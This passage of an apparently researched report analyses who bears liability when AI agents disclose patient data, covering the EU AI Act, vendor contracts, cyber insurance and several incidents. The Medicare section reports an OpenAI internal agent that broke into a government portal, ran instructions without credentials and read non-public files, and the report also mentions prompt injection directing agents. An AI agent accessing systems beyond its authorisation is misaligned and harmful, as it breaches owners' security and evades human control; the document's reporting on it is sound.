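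An agent that is not a medical device can still be high-risk if its use appears on a separate list. One listed use is deciding, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential public services such as health care. A public hospital's discharge agent may therefore be high-risk if it decides who qualifies for publicly funded home nursing. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* reports that the European Commission's draft guidance also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a vendor might not avoid the rules by splitting the decision among several smaller agents.

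The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and protect the system against attacks. The security duty covers inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which fits prompt injection. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A hospital that removed the approval step required by the instructions would break its own duty, even if the fine-tuner had built the agent properly.

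The AI Act may also require a report about a leak that injures no one. Its definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and personal data protection is one of those rights. For AI systems that are medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for this type of breach, since the MDR already covers injuries. The provider could therefore have to report a serious GDPR breach by the treatment agent to a national authority. No authority has yet had to decide how serious a leak must be, and the rule will have little effect on devices until the high-risk classification starts in August 2028.

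### How a party that changes a system becomes its provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another party can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case explicitly covers general-purpose AI systems.

Suppose a hospital licenses a general assistant and instructs it to recommend treatments. If this makes the system high-risk, the hospital replaces the original company as the provider of that particular system. The hospital could object that devices it makes for its own patients don't need assessment by a notified body, so the system is not high-risk. That argument follows the wording of the classification rule, but accepting it would give patients less protection when a hospital builds the agent than when a specialist company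 does.

The original company must normally help the new provider by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving it access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A model developer could put such a ban in its standard terms. A hospital that ignored the ban would take on the provider's duties without any right under this provision to the information it needs to meet them.

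Fine-tuners also need information from their suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with the companies that supply its model, tools and other components, and these must give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The 2026 amendments made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine. The maximum is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

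According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses at least about one third as much computing power as the original training. Fine-tuning a discharge product would almost never reach that threshold. But the fine-tuner can still be fully responsible for the agent it sells, even if it changed only a small part of the model.

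In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modification and on suppliers' responsibilities, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE. This guidance is particularly important for agents because vendors update them often. A change that the provider planned for and covered in its original assessment is generally not a substantial modification, so companies that fine-tune models have a reason to describe expected updates before they sell the product.

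### The 2026 delay and its effect on devices

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for devices. A discharge agent that decides eligibility for public care could therefore face the duties eight months before an agent that recommends drugs.

Device makers had wanted more than a delay. The European Parliament proposed leaving most AI requirements for devices to the MDR and its sister regulation on diagnostic tests. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry group had also sought a single set of procedures, but the final agreement kept devices under both the AI Act and the device regulations. Machinery makers did get a single set of procedures. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that this will save a typical small or medium-sized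 manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, lobbied on the issue, so its estimate deserves some caution.

Device makers may still get some relief from the AI Act. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product laws such as the MDR already give equal or better protection. It can limit the security requirements and even Article 25. The Commission must not reduce the overall level of protection, so it should be hard to drop the AI Act's security duty for devices if the MDR protects patients' health better than their privacy. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving devices to the same part of the AI Act as machinery, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

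The amendments also introduce a list of technical codes that includes "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies. An organisation applying to become a notified body for AI systems must use these codes to describe what it is competent to assess. Fine-tuners may have trouble finding an assessor at first if few organisations can show experience with agents.

If a provider sells the first unit of an agent before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A fine-tuner could therefore launch a treatment agent in July 2028 and avoid the high-risk duties for as long as it made no significant design changes. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

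### What device law adds to privacy law

Device law lets regulators act against a fine-tuner that never handled patient data. If the treatment agent runs on the hospital's own machines and exposes records because of a design flaw, the FDA or a European device authority can investigate the maker and require corrections within its powers.

Medical device law usually does not cover agents that only book transport, handle referrals or write to insurers, and these are among the agents most likely to send data to the wrong company. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products and software, partly fills this gap. Most of its duties start in December 2027. It excludes products covered by the MDR but can apply to administrative software that hospitals install. It generally does not cover software that a company offers purely as an online service.

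Patients gain little directly from device rules. They cannot sue to enforce the US device statute, though a breach may support a negligence claim in some states. Device status can also weaken a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices approved through FDA's most demanding process. Most software devices reach the market through less demanding routes, where this defence is usually much weaker. In Europe, an injured patient would rely on product liability law, which applies whether or not the agent is a medical device.

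The classification rules also give vendors a reason to require human approval for treatment recommendations but not for data disclosures. A US fine-tuner can try to keep its product outside device law by having a doctor review every treatment recommendation, but having someone check where the agent sends patient records doesn't help it do so.

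## How do contracts and insurance move the cost?

A contract between a hospital and its vendors settles how they divide the cost of a disclosure, and an insurer may then pay part of each share. The contract cannot cancel what either side owes to regulators or patients. The 1,200 patients in the discharge example can still sue the hospital or the fine-tuner, because the patients did not sign the contract.

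### The clauses that decide who pays

A hospital usually has both a business associate agreement (BAA) and a service agreement with a vendor that handles protected health information. HIPAA dictates much of the BAA, but it neither requires the vendor to indemnify the hospital nor restricts caps on liability. Those terms are usually in the service agreement, so a hospital can have a BAA that complies with HIPAA and still recover very little from the vendor.

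A vendor that uses PHI in ways the BAA doesn't permit has broken the contract, whether or not it was careless. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises hospitals to check that the BAA explicitly allows access by every company in the system, including subcontractors and hosting providers. It also warns against using PHI to train general-purpose models. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* describes agreements that let the vendor train on PHI without patients' authorisation or any other basis in HIPAA. A hospital that signed such an agreement could hardly blame the vendor for the training, and might itself have broken HIPAA.

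Precise security promises are easier to enforce than general ones. If the fine-tuner promised "reasonable safeguards", the hospital would need experts to show that the fine-tuner's defences against prompt injection fell short. If the fine-tuner promised to block every message to a recipient outside the hospital's approved list, a single message delivered to such a recipient would prove a breach of contract.

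An indemnity often covers only claims by outsiders, such as a lawsuit by patients. The hospital then pays for its own investigators and breach notification letters unless the contract covers those costs too. Even a broad indemnity may not cover a regulator's fine, because courts in some places will not let an organisation pass its penalty to someone else.

A liability cap limits the total a vendor will pay. Contracts often lift it for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake), and some set a separate, higher cap for data breaches. Most contracts also exclude "consequential" damages (losses that follow only indirectly from the broken promise), but it can be hard to tell which losses are indirect. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit treated the lost value of an email list as consequential, so the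 customer could not recover it from the marketing service that hackers had breached. A hospital can avoid much of this argument if the contract lists notification costs and patients' claims as direct damages.

The notice period also affects the cost, because a slow report gives the wrong recipient longer to use the files. Cohen, the Akerman lawyer, recommends in TechTarget that the parties put breach notification timelines in the contract. The hospital also needs a right to the vendor's logs, or it may be unable to prove a claim that the contract allows.

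HIPAA requires the fine-tuner to pass its data restrictions down to subcontractors, but not its financial terms. Suppose the fine-tuner has promised to pay the hospital up to $1 million, while the messaging service has capped its liability to the fine-tuner at $50,000. If the service misroutes the referrals, as in cause 3, the fine-tuner could have to cover $950,000 itself for another company's mistake, and it may not have the money.

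### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer BAAs to health customers. These agreements cover the developers' own services but leave out most of what happens when an agent connects to another company. Anthropic's BAA does not cover data sent to third parties through connectors, which link its Claude models to other software. OpenAI similarly warns in *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* that its BAA does not cover a connected service just because the feature is available.

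| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Covered | Covered in ChatGPT, which uses OpenAI's own index and sends no queries to outside search companies |
| Opening web pages | Web fetch is unavailable to HIPAA-ready API customers | Browser use in the cloud is not covered |
| Connectors and outside tools | Available, but the BAA does not cover data sent to third parties | Plugins are covered, but the outside service may not be |
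| Running code with internet access | Not covered | Not covered |

For a discharge agent, the gap in coverage comes when data leave the hospital. The developer's business associate agreement (BAA) can cover the model while it reads the record and writes the referral, but not the messaging service that receives the referral, which needs its own BAA. Staff can also use some uncovered features without an administrator's approval. In Claude Code, for instance, they can connect the model to tools on their own computers unless the hospital's settings prevent it.

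OpenAI's BAA also excludes ChatGPT tasks that start automatically in response to activity in a connected app, although this feature is off by default. If a hospital turned this on so that an agent started work whenever a referral arrived by email, the BAA would not cover that use. The exclusion applies to ChatGPT, so it may not affect a fine-tuner that builds its own software on OpenAI's models.

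OpenAI and Anthropic both leave supervision to the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions their agents take and the "content they share on your behalf". Customers must also set appropriate limits and review the agents' communications. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for data once the data reach another company's application. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer decides where human review is appropriate, and Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features.

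The November 2024 version of OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum, which contains its BAA, goes further by making the customer solely responsible for matching each patient to the right output. The customer must also ensure that only trained and qualified people use or disclose that output in health care work. If a fine-tuner's agent sends referrals that nobody has checked, the fine-tuner may be breaking its contract with OpenAI even before a referral goes to the wrong recipient.

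### What the developers would pay

Anthropic's commercial terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude consequential damages. These limits apply to negligence as well as breach of contract. California law governs the terms for American customers, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but an agent's disclosure will almost always be accidental.

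The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement also caps liability at 12 months' fees. If OpenAI breaks its security promises, the customer can claim indirect losses, but the cap still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The Healthcare Addendum has its own cap of $1 million or three times the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. That cap is better for most hospitals, though the addendum lists no exception for gross negligence.

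Both companies' standard terms indemnify customers against claims that the companies' services infringe intellectual property, but not against patients' privacy claims. Customers promise more in return. Anthropic's terms, for example, require a customer to defend the company against outside claims related to data the customer supplied, and this obligation has no cap. So if the patients sued Anthropic over their discharge records, the fine-tuner might have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own. The obligation does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law.

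The terms protect hospitals better on training than on breach notices. Anthropic may not train models on customers' content, and OpenAI may not use it to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI promises to report breaches "promptly" but doesn't specify a number of days.

### A breach costing $5 million

Suppose a disclosure costs the hospital $5 million in investigation, letters, legal fees and settlements. The fine-tuner's contract caps its liability at $1 million. The model developer's contract caps its liability at 12 months' fees, which came to $200,000. Assume that both companies are liable for shares of the loss that exceed their caps, and that no exception lifts either cap.

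If the developer and the fine-tuner both pay in full, the hospital recovers $1.2 million and bears $3.8 million of the cost, or 76%. If the fine-tuner is insolvent and pays nothing, the hospital recovers only the developer's $200,000 and bears $4.8 million, or 96%.

Who bears the cost depends heavily on who signed the contract with the developer. Often the fine-tuner buys access to the model, so the hospital has no contract with the developer.

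| Developer's contract | Hospital's cost if both pay | Hospital's cost if the fine-tuner is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| With the hospital, capped at 12 months' fees | $3.8 million | $4.8 million |
| With the hospital, capped as in OpenAI's addendum | $3 million | $4 million |
| With the fine-tuner only, capped at 12 months' fees | $4 million | $5 million |

In the second row, three times the fees is $600,000, so the $1 million minimum applies. In the last row, the developer pays its $200,000 to the fine-tuner, which reduces the fine-tuner's loss but not the hospital's. If the fine-tuner is insolvent, that money goes to its creditors, including the hospital, which may get a small share.

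These are the best results the hospital can expect under the contracts alone. The developer would probably deny that it had broken any promise, and if it won that argument, the hospital would recover nothing from it.

### What cyber insurance pays

A cyber policy usually pays for investigators, lawyers and breach notices, and for defending and settling patients' claims. Many policies also cover regulators' fines where the law allows. The hospital pays the first part of the loss, called the retention, and everything above the policy's limit.

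Suppose the hospital in the example has a $3 million policy with a $250,000 retention. After recovering $1.2 million from the two companies, it has $3.8 million left to pay. The insurer covers $3 million of that and the hospital pays $800,000. If the fine-tuner is insolvent, the hospital pays $1.8 million. An insurer that has paid can normally take over the hospital's claims against the vendors, but the same caps limit what it can recover.

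Insurers may dispute whether their policies cover an agent's mistake. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents are raising new questions about those definitions. In cause 4, an attacker directs the agent, but the agent uses access that the hospital gave it. An insurer could argue that this is not "unauthorised access", while the hospital would reply that nobody authorised the attacker to direct the agent. Causes 1 and 2 involve no attacker, so the hospital needs a policy that covers accidental disclosure. For cause 3, the policy must cover data held by a vendor.

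A hospital's statements to its insurer can also affect its coverage. In 2015 Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital system, to recover a $4.125 million settlement that the insurer had funded after patients' records became accessible on the internet. The insurer alleged that Cottage had not maintained the security practices described in its application. A court dismissed the suit because the policy required the parties to try mediation or a similar process first. A hospital that tells its insurer it has tight access controls while its staff deploy unapproved agents would give the insurer a similar argument.

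Cyber policies are still the most stable source of cover for AI-related breaches, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’*. The law firm says insurers are cutting back cover more in professional liability policies and in those that protect directors and managers. Insurers narrow each type of policy separately, which can leave a loss that no policy covers.

### The AI exclusions introduced from 2026

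In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers everyday claims such as injuries to visitors. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out what each one removes:

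- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes some privacy claims.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

ISO's definition of generative AI clearly covers an agent that writes referrals. It includes any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

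These exclusions probably change little for patients' privacy claims, because many general liability policies have excluded the disclosure of personal information since ISO introduced standard wording to do so in 2014. They matter more for claims of physical injury. If the woman with the new hip falls because the fine-tuner's product sent her referral to the wrong company, CG 35 08 could leave the fine-tuner without cover for her claim.

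A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley could make it harder for the hospital to recover money. It applies to directors' insurance and to errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a company's professional mistakes cost its customers money. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion, which removes coverage for losses "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. A small fine-tuner may depend on errors and omissions insurance to pay the $1 million it has promised. If its policy had this exclusion, it would have to find the money itself and would be more likely to become insolvent. A hospital can guard against this by requiring the fine-tuner to carry insurance without an AI exclusion and to provide a copy of the policy.

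Insurers have not yet shown how widely they will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal in July, expected insurers to adopt them quickly in most types of policy, but thought some would hold back to keep customers or would cover AI for a higher premium. Two RAND researchers read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most insurers had stated no position (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named an AI-related data breach among four kinds of loss that involve different policies, but did not specify which policy would pay for which loss (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*).

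A hospital with an exclusion in its policy may still be able to argue that it is covered. Jones Day points out that courts require clear wording in exclusions and read them narrowly, in favour of cover. It also suggests negotiating exceptions for incidental AI use, negligence and security failures. The last two would cover much of the discharge example.

### Is this division of the cost fair?

Hospitals can argue that they never really agreed to these terms. OpenAI's API customers accept a "standard BAA" in their account settings, and Anthropic's enterprise customers can accept its BAA when they switch on HIPAA compliance. A large hospital system may be able to negotiate, but a rural hospital probably cannot. Foley & Lardner has seen AI vendors disclaim indemnities so broadly that they had almost no liability left. Hospitals also cannot easily check what they are buying. Under the Services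 Agreement, OpenAI will send a customer its latest security audit report once a year, which is much less than a right to inspect the model.

Hospitals can also object that a cap based on fees does not depend on the amount of harm. If an agent costs $200,000 a year, the developer's maximum payment is the same whether the agent exposes 1,200 records or a million.

Vendors reply that the hospital controls the settings that matter most, such as what the agent can access and whether a person approves each message. A developer with thousands of customers cannot inspect all those choices, and its fees do not cover insurance against the risks they create. A single flaw could also harm many customers at once. If 100 hospitals together paid a developer $20 million a year and a flaw caused a $5 million breach at each, full liability would cost the developer $500 million.

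The argument about control is strong for cause 1, where the hospital gave the agent far too much access, but it does not justify a cap that applies no matter who made the mistake. In cause 2, the fine-tuner's liability stops at $1 million even if the hospital configured everything properly. If control were the real concern, the contract could reduce the vendor's share when the hospital's settings contributed to the loss and leave the vendor fully liable for its own errors.

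A better reason for a cap is that many simultaneous claims could bankrupt the vendor, which would then pay nobody. But that supports a limit the vendor can afford or insure, which could be well above one year's fees from one customer. OpenAI's $1 million minimum for health customers is closer to such a limit, though it would still cover only a fifth of the loss in the example.

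## Who was held responsible in the incidents so far?

Regulators, courts and governments have begun to handle cases where AI tools, or the companies that sell them, exposed patient data or broke into health systems. Few of these cases closely resemble the discharge example, but they show who has had to notify patients, answer officials and pay.

### A notetaker at hospital rounds in Ontario

On 23 September 2024, liver specialists at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, held their rounds by video. Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, joined the meeting without notice and recorded it. It then emailed 65 people a summary with access to the full transcript, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. The hospital had never approved the tool, which was running on the account of a physician who had left the hospital more than a year earlier and was not at the meeting.

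Two security gaps let the AI tool Otter.ai into a hospital meeting, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). While working at the hospital, a physician had used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy. When he left in June 2023, the organiser did not remove him from the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his personal calendar. He installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, and it found the meeting link in that calendar.

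This is the incident in which software came closest to disclosing patient data by its own action. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, calls the tool the physician's AI agent because it can scan a calendar, join meetings, transcribe them and share the results without direct action by the user. That label is open to dispute, because joining every meeting in a calendar and emailing everyone invited could be a fixed routine that involves none of the planning a discharge agent does when it picks a home-care company. The difference hardly matters for the seven patients, because the email was sent before anyone had looked at it in either case.

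The hospital handled most of the response. It cancelled the tool's invitation and told the 65 recipients to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his accounts and devices. The hospital also told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond to that request.

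On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the privacy commissioner and wrote to five of the patients. The other two had died. The hospital sent one letter to an estate trustee and, because it knew of no trustee for the other patient, placed a copy in that patient's electronic record.

The commissioner's office replied on 27 October 2025 with a letter of recommendations. Among other things, it asked the hospital to:

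- send Otter.ai its own formal request to delete the patients' information
- delete the email from the accounts of the 12 people who had left, and follow up with any who had received it at an outside address
- audit how it removes departing staff's access, including calendar invitations
- hold participants in a virtual lobby until the host admits each one, in any online meeting about patients
- bring its framework for buying and using AI note-taking tools into line with the commissioner's guidance

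The hospital had until 27 January 2026 to report on its progress. The commissioner's office imposed no fine in its letter but reserved the right to reopen the case. It also told the hospital to warn staff that a privacy breach can lead to administrative penalties. The hospital's training material already mentioned fines of up to C$200,000 for individuals and C$1 million for organisations.

In its letter, the commissioner's office addressed all of these recommendations to the hospital and asked nothing of Otter.ai or the former physician. The hospital was the "custodian" of the records under Ontario's health privacy law, a position similar to that of a covered entity under HIPAA, and the office expected the hospital, rather than the account holder, to pursue Otter.ai.

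There is a good case for starting with the hospital, because it could easily have prevented the disclosure by removing one name from an invitation, and it had 15 months to do so. A meeting lobby would have kept the tool out even with the old invitation in place. But the hospital did not choose or design the tool. Scassa warns that people may not know everything such tools do or how their default settings work. The company that designs those settings could change them for every hospital at once. Otter.ai may still have to answer for its product elsewhere, because a judge allowed California privacy claims against it to proceed in August 2026.

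### Serviceaide's open database

In the Catholic Health case, the vendor, Serviceaide, was held responsible, and the hospital network largely was not. Serviceaide provided IT support to the network and held a database of its patients' information. Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* puts the number affected at 483,126. No AI agent's action caused the exposure, and "Agentic AI" in the headline refers to what Serviceaide sells.

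According to Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), information in the database was "inadvertently made publicly available". The company found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but could not rule it out. The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation* instead describes an outsider with unauthorised access to the company's network. The notice is the better source because it is the company's own account and the less flattering one, since a company that left a database open cannot blame a hacker.

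The notice gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2024 | Patient information becomes publicly available |
| 5 November 2024 | The exposure ends |
| 15 November 2024 | Serviceaide learns of it |
| 20 March 2025 | An outside firm finishes reviewing the data |
| 9 May 2025 | Serviceaide writes to patients |

Patients therefore waited 175 days after the company learned of the exposure. Serviceaide attributed the wait to a long review of the data, then further checks and a search for addresses. HIPAA gives the vendor and then the hospital up to 60 days each, counted from the discovery of the incident rather than the end of the investigation. If both had used every day allowed, the letters would have been due by 15 March 2025, eight weeks before Serviceaide sent them. Either the vendor or the hospital network probably missed its limit. Which one depends on when Serviceaide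 told Catholic Health, a date missing from the notice to patients.

Patients filed eleven proposed class actions, which a New York state court combined into one case against Serviceaide. The company denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, then agreed to pay $1.8 million before the court ruled on that request. Patients could claim up to $5,000 for documented losses, such as money lost to identity theft, or a cash payment the parties estimated at $50.

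The $1.8 million would come to $3.73 each if divided equally among all 483,126 patients, before lawyers' fees, administrative costs and payments to the 15 patients who represented the group. The $50 estimate works only if few people claim. If a third of the fund went on fees and costs and nobody claimed for documented losses, the remaining $1.2 million would cover 24,000 payments of $50, enough for about 5% of the patients. Low claim rates are normal in settlements of this kind, so the estimate may well be realistic, but most of the patients would then receive nothing.

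The settlement needed a judge's final approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 16 September 2026. It is unclear whether the judge approved it.

Catholic Health was not a defendant in the combined case, perhaps because Serviceaide wrote the breach letters under its own name and said that it held the data. Serviceaide also reported the breach to HHS. The agreement resolves the patients' claims but does not prevent HHS from pursuing either organisation.

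### Staff uploads at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere

An employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore exposed patient data by using an unauthorized AI tool. Colon (2026) reported the incident on 25 October in *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*. The hospital alerted 3,182 patients and offered credit monitoring, according to Diaz (2026) in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*.

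A local news account, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), describes a spreadsheet covering admissions and treatment between May and September 2026. The spreadsheet may have included names, record numbers, medications and clinicians' names, but not Social Security numbers. After an internal review found the upload, the hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file. It also asked the AI company directly to delete the information, as the Ontario commissioner had told the other hospital to do.

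It is not publicly known how much of the data the AI company kept. If the tool was a consumer product, the hospital probably had no business associate agreement with the company that ran it, and so no contractual right to make the company delete the data or prove that it had. The incident became public less than six weeks ago, so any investigation or lawsuit would be at an early stage.

Other institutions reported similar uploads that autumn. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned on 6 September that patient information had been misused in AI research. Staff had entered the data into AI and machine learning tools between 10 and 20 June, at least 11 weeks earlier. The data included record numbers and clinical details but no patient names. 葉 (2026) reports in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機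 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* that Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave the staff involved more training.

The same article covers two mental health facilities run by Washington State. At one, Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names, diagnoses and medication. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients there. Four more patients were affected at Western State Hospital. Both facilities told the employees to delete everything they had uploaded before closing their accounts.

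In each of these cases, the institution where the employee worked investigated and dealt with the patients, while the AI company at most received a deletion request. That is reasonable when a person pastes records into a general-purpose tool, because the company did not seek the data and may not know that they are medical records. These cases are a poorer guide to what would happen if an agent bought by a hospital sent out records by itself, because the hospital would have a contract with the vendor, and the vendor would have designed the product for patient data.

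Uploads like these may be common. 葉 cites a HIPAA Journal survey in which 40% of hospital employees said they had found colleagues using unauthorised AI tools, and 20% admitted to using one themselves. The first figure is not a rate of use, since many employees may have noticed the same colleague. Some of the tools may never have received patient data.

### OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal

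The model developer OpenAI has had to answer for an agent it was running itself. In June 2026 it assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

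OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that an OpenAI agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient-level records or personal information. No hospital had deployed the agent, but the incident is relevant to accountability because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it could not say that a customer had given the agent too much access.

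OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after documenting it. The message went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

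OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The delay was not extraordinary by the standards of health privacy law. A business associate that took 29 days to tell a hospital about a breach would be within HIPAA's outer limit.

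OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which describes the access as unauthorised and part of internal training and evaluation. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its response "fell short" and confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. Smalley and Greig reported that one belonged to Victoria's health department. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

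The government ordered a review by its own agencies. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, found that OpenAI had been constructive once it made contact, but that the timing and method of its first disclosure were inadequate. The review also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident, so officials were slow to consider the wider consequences.

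On 10 November the government said it had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

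In late September, the government intended to pursue criminal charges over the June break-in if it could, but had not yet worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

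Australia's existing computer crime offences generally require someone to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI did. The review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would then examine the company's precautions instead of having to find an employee who meant the agent to break in. European regulators already take a similar approach to fines under the GDPR.

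OpenAI has promised an Australian task force and credits for government work from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services. These commitments are voluntary, not penalties imposed by an authority.

### What the incidents have in common

| Incident | Who notified | Who answered, and to whom | Result | Who was largely left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario hospital, 2024 | The hospital | The hospital, to the privacy commissioner | Recommendations and no fine | Otter.ai and the former physician |
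| Serviceaide, 2024 | The vendor | The vendor, to patients in court | A $1.8 million settlement, subject to the judge's approval | Catholic Health |
| Johns Hopkins Bayview, 2026 | The hospital | The hospital, to its patients | Credit monitoring | The AI company |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, to the government and parliament | An apology and plans for new laws | No other company had a known part |

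The two hospitals were responsible for the records, Serviceaide held the exposed database, and OpenAI was running the agent. None of them was held accountable merely for training a model. This matches how HIPAA and the GDPR assign duties. It also suggests that a model developer faces less risk of being held accountable when a customer deploys the agent than when the developer runs it.

But a simpler explanation is that authorities and lawyers may start with whoever contacts them and look no further, particularly when the harm is small. In every case, the organisation that had to answer for the incident had also reported it. The Ontario commissioner knew about the breach because the hospital had described it, and Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI. These incidents don't show which explanation is right, because the organisation in control also reported the incident each time.

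A company that holds patient data is not always held responsible for it. Otter.ai may still have had a recording of seven patients' details a year after the meeting, but the commissioner's office told the hospital to write to the company. A different regulator might have contacted Otter.ai itself. Britain's ICO fined Advanced directly, though that case did not involve AI agents.

Only Serviceaide agreed to pay affected people, and its breach was by far the largest. At the same $3.73 per person, a settlement for the 1,200 patients in the discharge example would total about $4,500, less than a lawyer would charge for the first week of work. The total could be higher, because smaller settlements often pay more per person and claims over diagnoses that reached an identified stranger are worth more than claims over data that someone might have seen.

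Three of the incidents have so far led to a response from a regulator, a court or a government, and in all three the organisation in control of the data or the agent had to answer for the incident. Three cases are very little evidence. Even if that organisation had to answer in only 37% of all such incidents, it would still have to answer in all three of three randomly chosen cases about one time in 20. These cases are also far from a random sample, because they come from three countries with different laws and became public because they were large, unusual or politically embarrassing.

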